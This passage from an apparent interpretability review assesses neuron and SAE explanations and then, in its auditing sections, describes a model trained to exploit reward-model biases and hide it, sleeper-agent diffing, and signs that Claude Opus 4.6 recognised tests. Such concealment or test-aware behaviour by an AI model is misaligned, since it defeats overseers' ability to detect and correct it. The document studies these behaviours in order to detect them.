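Their ablation result is harder to accept. They report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 small would predict almost as well using the same one-twentieth or so of its neurons for every token. The Gemma 3 models in the 23-model study by inneratom-ai needed at least a fifth of their neurons, even though a different set could be chosen for each token.

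#### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using four families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They paired models from different families, which differ in training data and design as well as seed. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated partner.

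This rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce many matches by chance. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of all neurons would have a mutual best partner. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained networks and on trained networks with misaligned inputs. The untrained networks gave few matches. The number of matches grew with model size in trained networks with aligned inputs, but not in either of these controls.

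In the trained models, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. A smaller share of the entries in a large model's catalogue will therefore be reusable. The correlations were signed, so in Qwen2.5, the one gated family, the counts may miss neurons whose activations match but with opposite signs.

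Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to competition for neurons. They propose that the most useful features each get their own neuron in every model, while the rest share neurons in combinations that vary between models, and that this second group grows faster. Consistent with this, the matched neurons were more selective in larger models and specialised more in areas such as code and mathematics. The explanations that transfer should therefore be among the easier ones to write.

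### Features from different random seeds

SAE feature labels can become outdated when the SAE is retrained, even if the language model hasn't changed. SAE training starts from random weights, so a second SAE trained on the same activations may divide them up differently.

Matching features is easier between two SAEs for the same layer, because both describe the same space and researchers can compare the features' directions without running any text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

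Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Unshared features often had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone with only the second SAE could search all its features without finding the citation feature, so a concept's absence from an SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

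Of fifty flagged features, about 21 would reappear in a new SAE for the Pythia layer and about 15 in one for the Llama layer, if the fifty are typical. The rest are usable only with the original SAE, so anyone who publishes a catalogue or list of flagged features should also publish the SAE's weights.

#### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated for each feature

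reappearance rate = share of the other 95 SAEs with a feature whose direction has a similarity of at least 0.7.

The average was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the SAEs were smaller and partly because only the decoder directions had to match. About 52% of features were stable (a rate of at least 0.95) and 10% were unstable (at most 0.05).

Removing unstable features did much less harm to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. GPT-5 could also tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

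A list of features ranked by their effect on the output should carry over better than a random selection of features. Unstable features are still a concern for someone looking for an uncommon behaviour, because on average they are active less than half as often as stable ones.

The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones and covered much the same region from one SAE to the next, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but each SAE divided it up differently, and features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If real unstable features arise in the same way, the region they share might carry over to another SAE even though the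 labels for individual features won't.

Checking whether features reappear across SAEs also separates trained models from random ones better than explanation scores do. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few features that reappeared. Researchers need at least two SAEs with different seeds to run this test. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs may overstate how reproducible the features are.

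#### Attempts to make features consistent

The position paper *Position* (2025) calls for consistency between training runs to become a standard goal, and proposes reporting the average similarity of matched features across two whole SAEs. This average is useful for comparing methods but less useful for deciding whether to reuse a particular feature's label. If half the features matched perfectly and half had a similarity of 0.3, the average would be 0.65, even though no feature had a similarity close to that.

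The choice of SAE alone makes a large difference. The next table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
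| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most consistent but reconstructs the activations less accurately. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, is as accurate as the larger TopK setting and more consistent, but uses more features per token. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

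Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was nearly as accurate as an ordinary SAE and contained many more stable features, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026; not the Transluce group) proposes a different remedy. It replaces the encoder's single calculation with a separate optimisation that finds the best combination of features for each input. Across four vision and language settings, this improved the consistency of the features' directions by 17.6% and of their activations by 35.9% relative to the average of six SAE methods, so the gains over the best of the six must be smaller.

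### A base model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so researchers can match neurons between the two models by number, although a neuron's function may change. Shone and Dunlap compared base and fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had already acquired in pretraining. This supports keeping the base model's explanations, at least as a first draft.

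The response ranking, however, can change with fine-tuning. Suppose a neuron in the base model responds to insults, mostly in quoted dialogue, and fine-tuning produces a chatbot that insults its users. The explanation "insults" still fits, but the neuron may now rank near the top on polite questions where it used to be inactive. An old list of flagged neurons is therefore a poor guide to the new model, and making a new one takes little compute.

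An investigator can check whether the explanations still apply after fine-tuning by running the fine-tuned model on the stored exemplars and some random passages, then correlating each neuron's new activations with its old ones. Neurons with a correlation near 1 can keep their explanations, and the explainer generates new ones for the rest. If 5% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed new explanations, these would cost about $1,050 at Transluce's prices.

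This check can miss the changes an investigator cares about most. If fine-tuning makes a recipe neuron also respond to a secret trigger phrase, its activations on the old passages may stay the same, giving a correlation of 1, because the new response appears only on text that contains the trigger.

SAE features need more care because both the model and the SAE can change. Keeping the base model's SAE preserves the feature numbering, but its reconstruction can get much worse if fine-tuning has moved the activations far from those it was trained on. Training a new SAE from scratch fixes the reconstruction but makes the comparison almost impossible to interpret, because at the rates Paulo and Belrose found, more than half of the features could look new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

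Starting every SAE from the same trained one removes the differences due to the random seed and lets researchers follow a feature by its number. A method published in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, further trains a single starting SAE in four stages, using different combinations of two models and two datasets. The researchers applied it to sleeper agents, models trained to behave differently when a trigger appears. Varying the data and the model separately helps to distinguish features that changed because of the new text from those that changed because of the new model. A feature can still drift during the extra training, so its old explanation needs testing again.

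Anthropic likens such comparisons to the tools programmers use to review the 50 changed lines in a million-line program. A project by its research fellows extends the approach beyond pairs of base and fine-tuned models. But units in unrelated models don't share numbering or a starting point, so researchers again have to match them before they can tell how the models differ.

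## Whether a unit does what its explanation says

The scores discussed so far mostly test whether an explanation predicts when a unit activates. Understanding why a model gave an answer also requires knowing how the unit affected that answer. An input explanation describes the text that activates a unit, and an output explanation describes how the unit changes what the model writes next.

The text that activates a neuron can differ greatly from the neuron's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, promotes the name "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. Suppose for simplicity that nothing else activated the neuron, and that someone rewrote its catalogue entry, which doesn't mention John, as "password-cracking software and the authorship of the Gospels". The new entry could get perfect scores for simulation,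 detection, fuzzing and purity. A reader would still think the neuron was an odd mixture of two topics, although it pushes the model towards the same word in both.

This neuron promotes "John" through its negative activations, so someone who read its output vector without checking the sign of the activations would conclude that it suppresses "John".

### Ablation, steering and swapping

An output explanation is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it means changing the activation. The table shows what three common interventions should do if the neuron promotes "John".

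| Intervention | Change to the neuron | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set it to zero on a prompt about the fourth Gospel | The logit of "John" falls |
| Steering | Force it to a strongly negative value on an unrelated prompt | The logit of "John" rises |
| Swapping | On a prompt about the second Gospel, give it the activation it had on the fourth | "John" gains on "Mark" |

Ablation tests whether the model relies on the neuron for a particular prompt. Steering tests whether the neuron can produce the effect, even where it is normally inactive. Swapping replaces the neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, to test whether the neuron carries the information that differs between them. In each case the logit of "John" is a better measure than the model's top answer, because several neurons usually contribute to recalling a fact and changing one may not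 change the answer.

### High-scoring explanations of GPT-2 neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues used both kinds of test on GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test, and sampled 300 of them.

For the input test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the explanation. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56. For example, one neuron with an explanation about four-digit years activated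 on "1959" but not on "2003".

The researchers counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. GPT-4 had written the explanations from the strongest activations, so this rule probably accounts for part of the low 50%. It should have raised the 64%, though, because even a barely active neuron counted as a success. Within the sample, explanations with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (the correlation with F1 was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

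Vague wording makes such error rates hard to measure. More than 30% of the GPT-2 explanations contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza, and the error rate depends on which reading the tester chooses.

#### The swapping test

For the output test, the researchers used simple tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of a group of neurons with those from the same prompt about another country. If those neurons encoded the country, the model should have named the other country's capital. Other tasks involved converting units, comparing years and choosing verb tenses.

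The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways to choose which ones to swap. One ranking used the explanations and their scores, another was random, and the third started with the neurons that were most active on the relevant words in the test prompts and least active on the other words. They swapped the top 1% of each ranking, then the top 6%, and so on up to a whole layer.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers did better than random, but much worse than those chosen by the third ranking. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

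The third ranking was based only on what activates each neuron, and it still identified neurons that mattered. It had the advantage of using activations from the test prompts. Even so, its success suggests that the explanations failed the output test partly because they misdescribed what activates the neurons, and that accurate descriptions might have done better.

An explanation can accurately describe which inputs activate a neuron without establishing what the neuron does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out that "numerical values" could describe both a neuron that detects a number and one that compares two numbers. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron's activation produced the expected answer. This is a demanding standard, since a neuron that reliably raises the logit of "John" a little would not meet it.

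### Explanations that describe the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) bases explanations on a unit's effects on the model's output. One feature in the paper is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they make it easy to see that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

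They tried two ways of finding out what a unit promotes. The first, VocabProj, works from the weights:

w = U × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the unit's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that converts the model's last internal state into logits. The result w has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, forces the unit to a high activation and finds the tokens whose logits change most on average.

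VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores what later layers do with the vector. It worked worse for units in early layers, which have more layers after them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) also describes how large weights can join components that never interact on real text. A list of promoted tokens may therefore include tokens that are irrelevant wherever the unit is active, and the way to check is to intervene on real text.

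Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that accounts for the effect of later layers. Elie's *J-space, open models* explains how it works. Researchers slightly change the residual stream at one layer, measure how the final layer responds, and average the response over many positions and prompts. They can use the resulting matrix to estimate which tokens a vector at that layer typically promotes, though its effect on a particular prompt may differ. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

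#### How input and output explanations compare

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored explanations of SAE features in three models and of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five. The test is lenient for neurons, because an unrelated explanation would pass about half the time.

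The output test steers the unit and two random others on three open-ended prompts at four strengths each, producing 12 texts per unit. The strengths are set so that each unit changes the model's next-token probabilities by a comparable amount. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the explanation and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches the explanation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

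Explanations written from activating text did better on the input test, and those written from the unit's effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. The Transluce explanations had the best input results of any method tried on the Llama neurons, but the output-based methods beat them on the output test. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally improved results on both tests. Units in MLP layers were harder to explain throughout, with output scores reaching only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream.

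The researchers also read the two explanations of 100 Gemma features side by side, considering explanations that had passed both tests:

- In 41% of cases, the explanations were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together.
- In 23%, the output explanation was a more general version of the input one.
- In 13%, they had no clear relation.

The last group shows the risk of relying on either test alone, since an explanation can pass one test while leaving out something important that the other explanation describes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo's group at EleutherAI even found a negative correlation between several input scores and a score based on interventions.

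Output explanations also help with features that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that were inactive on all the text in Neuronpedia's records and built prompts from the tokens each feature affects. This activated 576 of them, usually with just a start marker and one other token. An explainer that needs exemplars could not have described these features. However, output methods can describe only effects that words express, so a feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, may produce a meaningless list of tokens.

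### Neurons with several inputs and one output

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Each case is an occasion on which a neuron was active, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function. A neuron could promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once. The result also depends on how well the J-lens captures what a neuron contributes. But if the result holds up, a set of unrelated exemplars is weak evidence that a neuron's function is muddled. An entry that lists several topics that seem unconnected may lack the word that connects them.

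In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by using each neuron's exemplars, published explanation and J-lens readings together. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as methods that require training. This is much more encouraging than the result for GPT-2. It supports using the three kinds of evidence together, but doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Separate scores for input and output

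A single score can't show which half of an explanation is wrong. Puri and colleagues therefore add two measures to clarity and purity. Responsiveness tests whether passages that express the concept activate the unit more strongly than other passages, and runs from 0 to 1. Faithfulness tests whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept:

faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

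R₀ is the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the unit is set to zero. R is the highest share across several other settings. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit at zero and in 3% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.01 / 0.98, or about 0.01.

For 1,000 neurons in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, explanations averaged 0.74 on responsiveness and 0.01 on faithfulness. For SAE features at the same layer, the averages were 0.78 and 0.17.

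The faithfulness scores of neurons and features can't be compared fairly, because Puri and colleagues intervened on them differently. They set each feature to multiples of the highest activation they had seen for it, but multiplied each neuron's existing activation on a random passage. If that activation is 0.02, even ten times as much is only 0.2, which may be far below the level at which the neuron normally affects the output. Its explanation could be right about the output and still score close to zero. The measure also misses units that suppress a concept, because the frequency of a concept that appears in 2% of text can fall by at most two percentage points.

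Explanations written from the tokens a feature promotes had a faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for Puri and colleagues' own explanations, which were written from text that activates the feature. The token-based explanations scored lower on clarity, at 0.38 compared with 0.57. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same trade-off.

#### Better explainers and the output score

In the SAEExplainer experiments, He and colleagues tested whether a stronger explainer solves the problem. They used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two tests on six layers of three models, and the table gives the averages over the six layers.

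| Source of the explanations | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 57% | 59% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 62% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 71% | 63% |
| Activation Oracles | 50% | 60% |
| SAEExplainer | 74% | 67% |

Replacing the default explainer with GPT-5 raised the input score by 13 points but the output score by only 3. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the input score rose from 63% to 77% while the output score barely changed. GPT-5 wrote better summaries of the passages that activate a feature, but those passages often don't show how the feature affects the model's output.

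SAEExplainer had the best average on both tests, although its reward measured only activation. Its input includes the feature's direction, which determines what the feature adds to the residual stream, so it may have learned something about the output from this. Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, also receive the direction but scored lower than GPT-5 on the output test, so access to the direction isn't enough. In one layer of Gemma-2-27B, every method scored between 33% and 40% on the output test, where guessing gives 33%.

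### Explanations written by agents

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before explaining them. A judge model that read the resulting explanations could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison because, as with the "stop" feature, it contains few near misses. The explanation "religion and computer security" for the "John" neuron would give the right prediction on almost any random passage about cooking, sport or house prices. Passages about the Gospel of Mark or other password crackers would be a harder test, and the explanation would probably give the wrong prediction on many of them.

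Accuracy against random text is also a poor measure of how often a prediction of activity is right in practice. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. The judge will correctly identify 95 active passages and wrongly flag 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of its predictions of activity will be right.

Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. Such situations are rare in a random sample of ordinary text, so they hardly affect the 95%.

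#### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

Goodfire's simulation test is more informative. The researchers ablate a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse. They then put back activations that a language model predicted from the explanation alone, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = damage repaired by simulated activations / most damage that could be repaired

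If ablation increased the loss by 0.010, and 0.008 of that was repairable, a repair of 0.0058 would be a 73% recovery. Tigges and colleagues report 73% recovery for the range in which neurons are strongly active. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives most weight to the tokens on which the neuron affects the predictions, so a simulator's errors on other tokens barely lower its score.

The agents' explanations also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the explanations identify something that drives the neurons, since a merely plausible summary would be unlikely to produce such text. Like SAEExplainer's success rate, however, this test doesn't show whether the neurons also respond to things the explanations leave out.

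All three tests assess only what an explanation says about the neuron's input. Even in the simulation test, the explanation is used only to predict activations, and the neuron's own output vector turns them into an effect. An explanation of the "John" neuron that never mentioned John could therefore undo all the damage if it predicted the activations well. The figures also come from a single model, and as inneratom-ai found for sparsity, results from that model may not hold for others.

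### How interventions mislead

An intervention shows what happened when researchers changed the model, which isn't always what the unit does when nobody interferes.

#### Backup components

An ablation can have no visible effect because another part of the model takes over. A well-known example in GPT-2 small uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Feldhus and Kopf's survey includes a diagram of the circuit, which shows attention heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence and "backup name mover heads" that can do this if researchers remove the main ones. The six neurons that make Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an" can compensate for one another in the same way.

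If ablating the "John" neuron left the answer about the Gospel unchanged, the neuron could still have contributed to it, because other components may have compensated for the loss. To check, researchers can ablate the likely substitutes as well, or measure what the neuron adds directly to the logit, before later layers can compensate.

#### Unnatural activation values

Steering often uses activations far outside a unit's normal range. For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. When they pushed up neuron 271 in layer 7, the model said it was a smallpox virus.

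This result may not justify labeling the neuron "smallpox", because the strongest push adds a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream, regardless of the activations the neuron normally reaches. The next layer rescales the stream before using it. If the added vector is at right angles to the existing one, the combined vector is √(1 + 1.25²) ≈ 1.6 times as long, so rescaling reduces everything the stream already contained to about 62% of its usual strength.

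Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the researchers merely processed the same prompt in a different batch. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in every batch tried. A reliable persona is evidence of what the neuron's output vector can do at an extreme setting, but the neuron may never have that effect on ordinary text.

Ablation and swapping have milder versions of this problem. Zero is an unusual value for a neuron that is always active, so setting the neuron to its average is often safer. Swapping uses a value that the neuron does take, but may combine it with other activations that never occur with it.

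#### Side effects

Changing hundreds of units at once, as Transluce did in its number-comparison experiment, can alter an answer just by disrupting the model. Steering a single unit hard enough can also produce nonsense that happens to contain the expected word, and a judge that only looks for the concept could count this as a success. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their steered text was grammatical and meaningful.

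A steering test can also fail when the explanation is right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. A feature with few such connections may have little influence even when researchers activate it strongly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For the "John" neuron, useful controls would include the same intervention on a randomised copy of Llama, and equally large changes to other neurons in layer 28. Researchers should also track the logits of other names. If steering the neuron raises "Peter" and "Mary" as much as "John", the neuron promotes names in general, and an explanation that mentions only "John" is too narrow.

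## What audits based on explanations can and cannot show

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shopping assistant secretly favours one brand. An audit that relies on explanations has five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The auditor chooses inputs, such as a few hundred requests for advice. If the model favours the brand only among laptops and no request concerns laptops, the units responsible may stay inactive.
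2. A tool ranks the units. The ones responsible may fall just below the cut-off.
3. The auditor reads the explanations of the top units. Some are wrong, and others describe the text that activates a unit but not its effect on the answer.
4. The auditor forms a hypothesis. Five explanations that mention the brand may suggest favouritism, although the units may only be responding to its name in the requests.
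5. The auditor tests the hypothesis on the model's behaviour, for instance by swapping brand names in otherwise identical requests and counting the recommendations. A test with few requests or no control can mislead.

A mistake in the first four steps does limited harm if it leads the auditor to a wrong hypothesis, because a good behavioural test will show that the hypothesis is wrong. If the mistake instead keeps the auditor from thinking of the right hypothesis, the auditor has nothing to test and the audit ends with no problem found.

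Researchers measure how often the whole procedure works by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and checking whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

### A model with a hidden motive

In 2025 Marks and colleagues introduced a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for this purpose. Its hidden motive is to do whatever it expects to score highly with a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this motive. The first stage of training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, but others are dangerous, such as an aversion to recommending a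 visit to a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, an auditor who notices the chocolate still has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with features from an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. The features may therefore have mainly helped the agents search those documents. A developer can search its own training data directly, and some unwanted behaviours may not come from any particular documents.

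### Explaining a whole activation vector

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the task again with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA uses four or five short passages to describe the whole list of numbers in the residual stream at one token, rather than explaining single units.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the list of numbers in place of a word and writes a text about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, measured by

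variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average).

Both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. In early experiments without this initial training, some runs produced garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving.

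An auditor using an NLA must choose a layer and some tokens instead of ranking units. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. The researchers consider anything much longer than that impractical.

#### Results in the auditing game

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different sets of tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without access to the training data, agents with an NLA discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

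In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for something like a recipe, and the response included chocolate. The agent then applied the NLA across the response and found texts that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reason the model added it. The NLA helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

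The NLA had some advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. The researchers placed it just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through, as in the other Claude models, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that provide such evidence. When the agents could search the first-stage training data, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA added nothing.

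With a success rate of 12% to 15%, most audits of this model ended without the right answer. If runs were independent, repeating the audit ten times would give a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success. But most of the ten reports would still be wrong, and the auditor would need behavioural tests to decide which one to believe.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Nobody had planted a behaviour in this model, so the researchers had to check their findings by other methods.

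Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA's texts referred to Russian before the prompt had mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the texts mentioned that language long before the switch and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This confirmed a specific prediction about the data, though retraining without those examples would be an even stronger test.

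In another case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis with SAE features supported this. Some texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so an auditor who had read only that token might have reported that the model was deceptive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

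#### Recognising a test

NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. According to Anthropic, the NLA's texts showed signs of this in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked a measure of this belief by changing things that should affect it. The measure fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested.

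These percentages are useful for comparing one test with another but not as estimates of how often the model recognises a test. The researchers read 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 texts mentioned a test. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of producing such a text, they would count 22% of transcripts. Reading 200 tokens per transcript would raise that to 63% for the same model.

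The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test, but the NLA showed fewer signs of this than the model's own words did. The statement was a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If it took up 1% of the response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it 61% of the time. Sampling more tokens might not be enough, because even the NLA's texts for tokens next to the statement didn't mention a test.

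### Whether a text that reconstructs also explains

NLA texts contain false claims, such as invented quotations or the name of a particular king when the passage is only about his dynasty. An auditor can check such claims against the transcript. Claims about what the model is trying to do are harder to check, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the NLA's training gives no reason to believe them.

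They distinguish two parts of an explanation. Suppose an NLA writes that the model's internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to recover the numbers that make up that state. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be missing or false without affecting the score. If that claim does improve the reconstruction, it raises the score by bringing the result closer to the original numbers, and a false statement with similar wording could do the same.

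Šekrst and Geld point to an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which deleting true claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training. All the deleted claims were about the passage, so the experiment didn't test any claim about the model's aims.

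They raise a similar doubt about whether models recognize tests. The experiments show that something inside the model differs between tests and ordinary use. The difference could be a belief about being tested, or a response to artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks, which the same changes would also affect.

#### Evidence for and against the objection

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend reading NLA texts for recurring themes and testing the hypotheses they suggest by other means. Their best evidence that the texts capture more than the topic comes from editing them. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with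 the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering with a random vector had less effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word matters, but reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that the state influences the answer, but they think it leaves open whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers.

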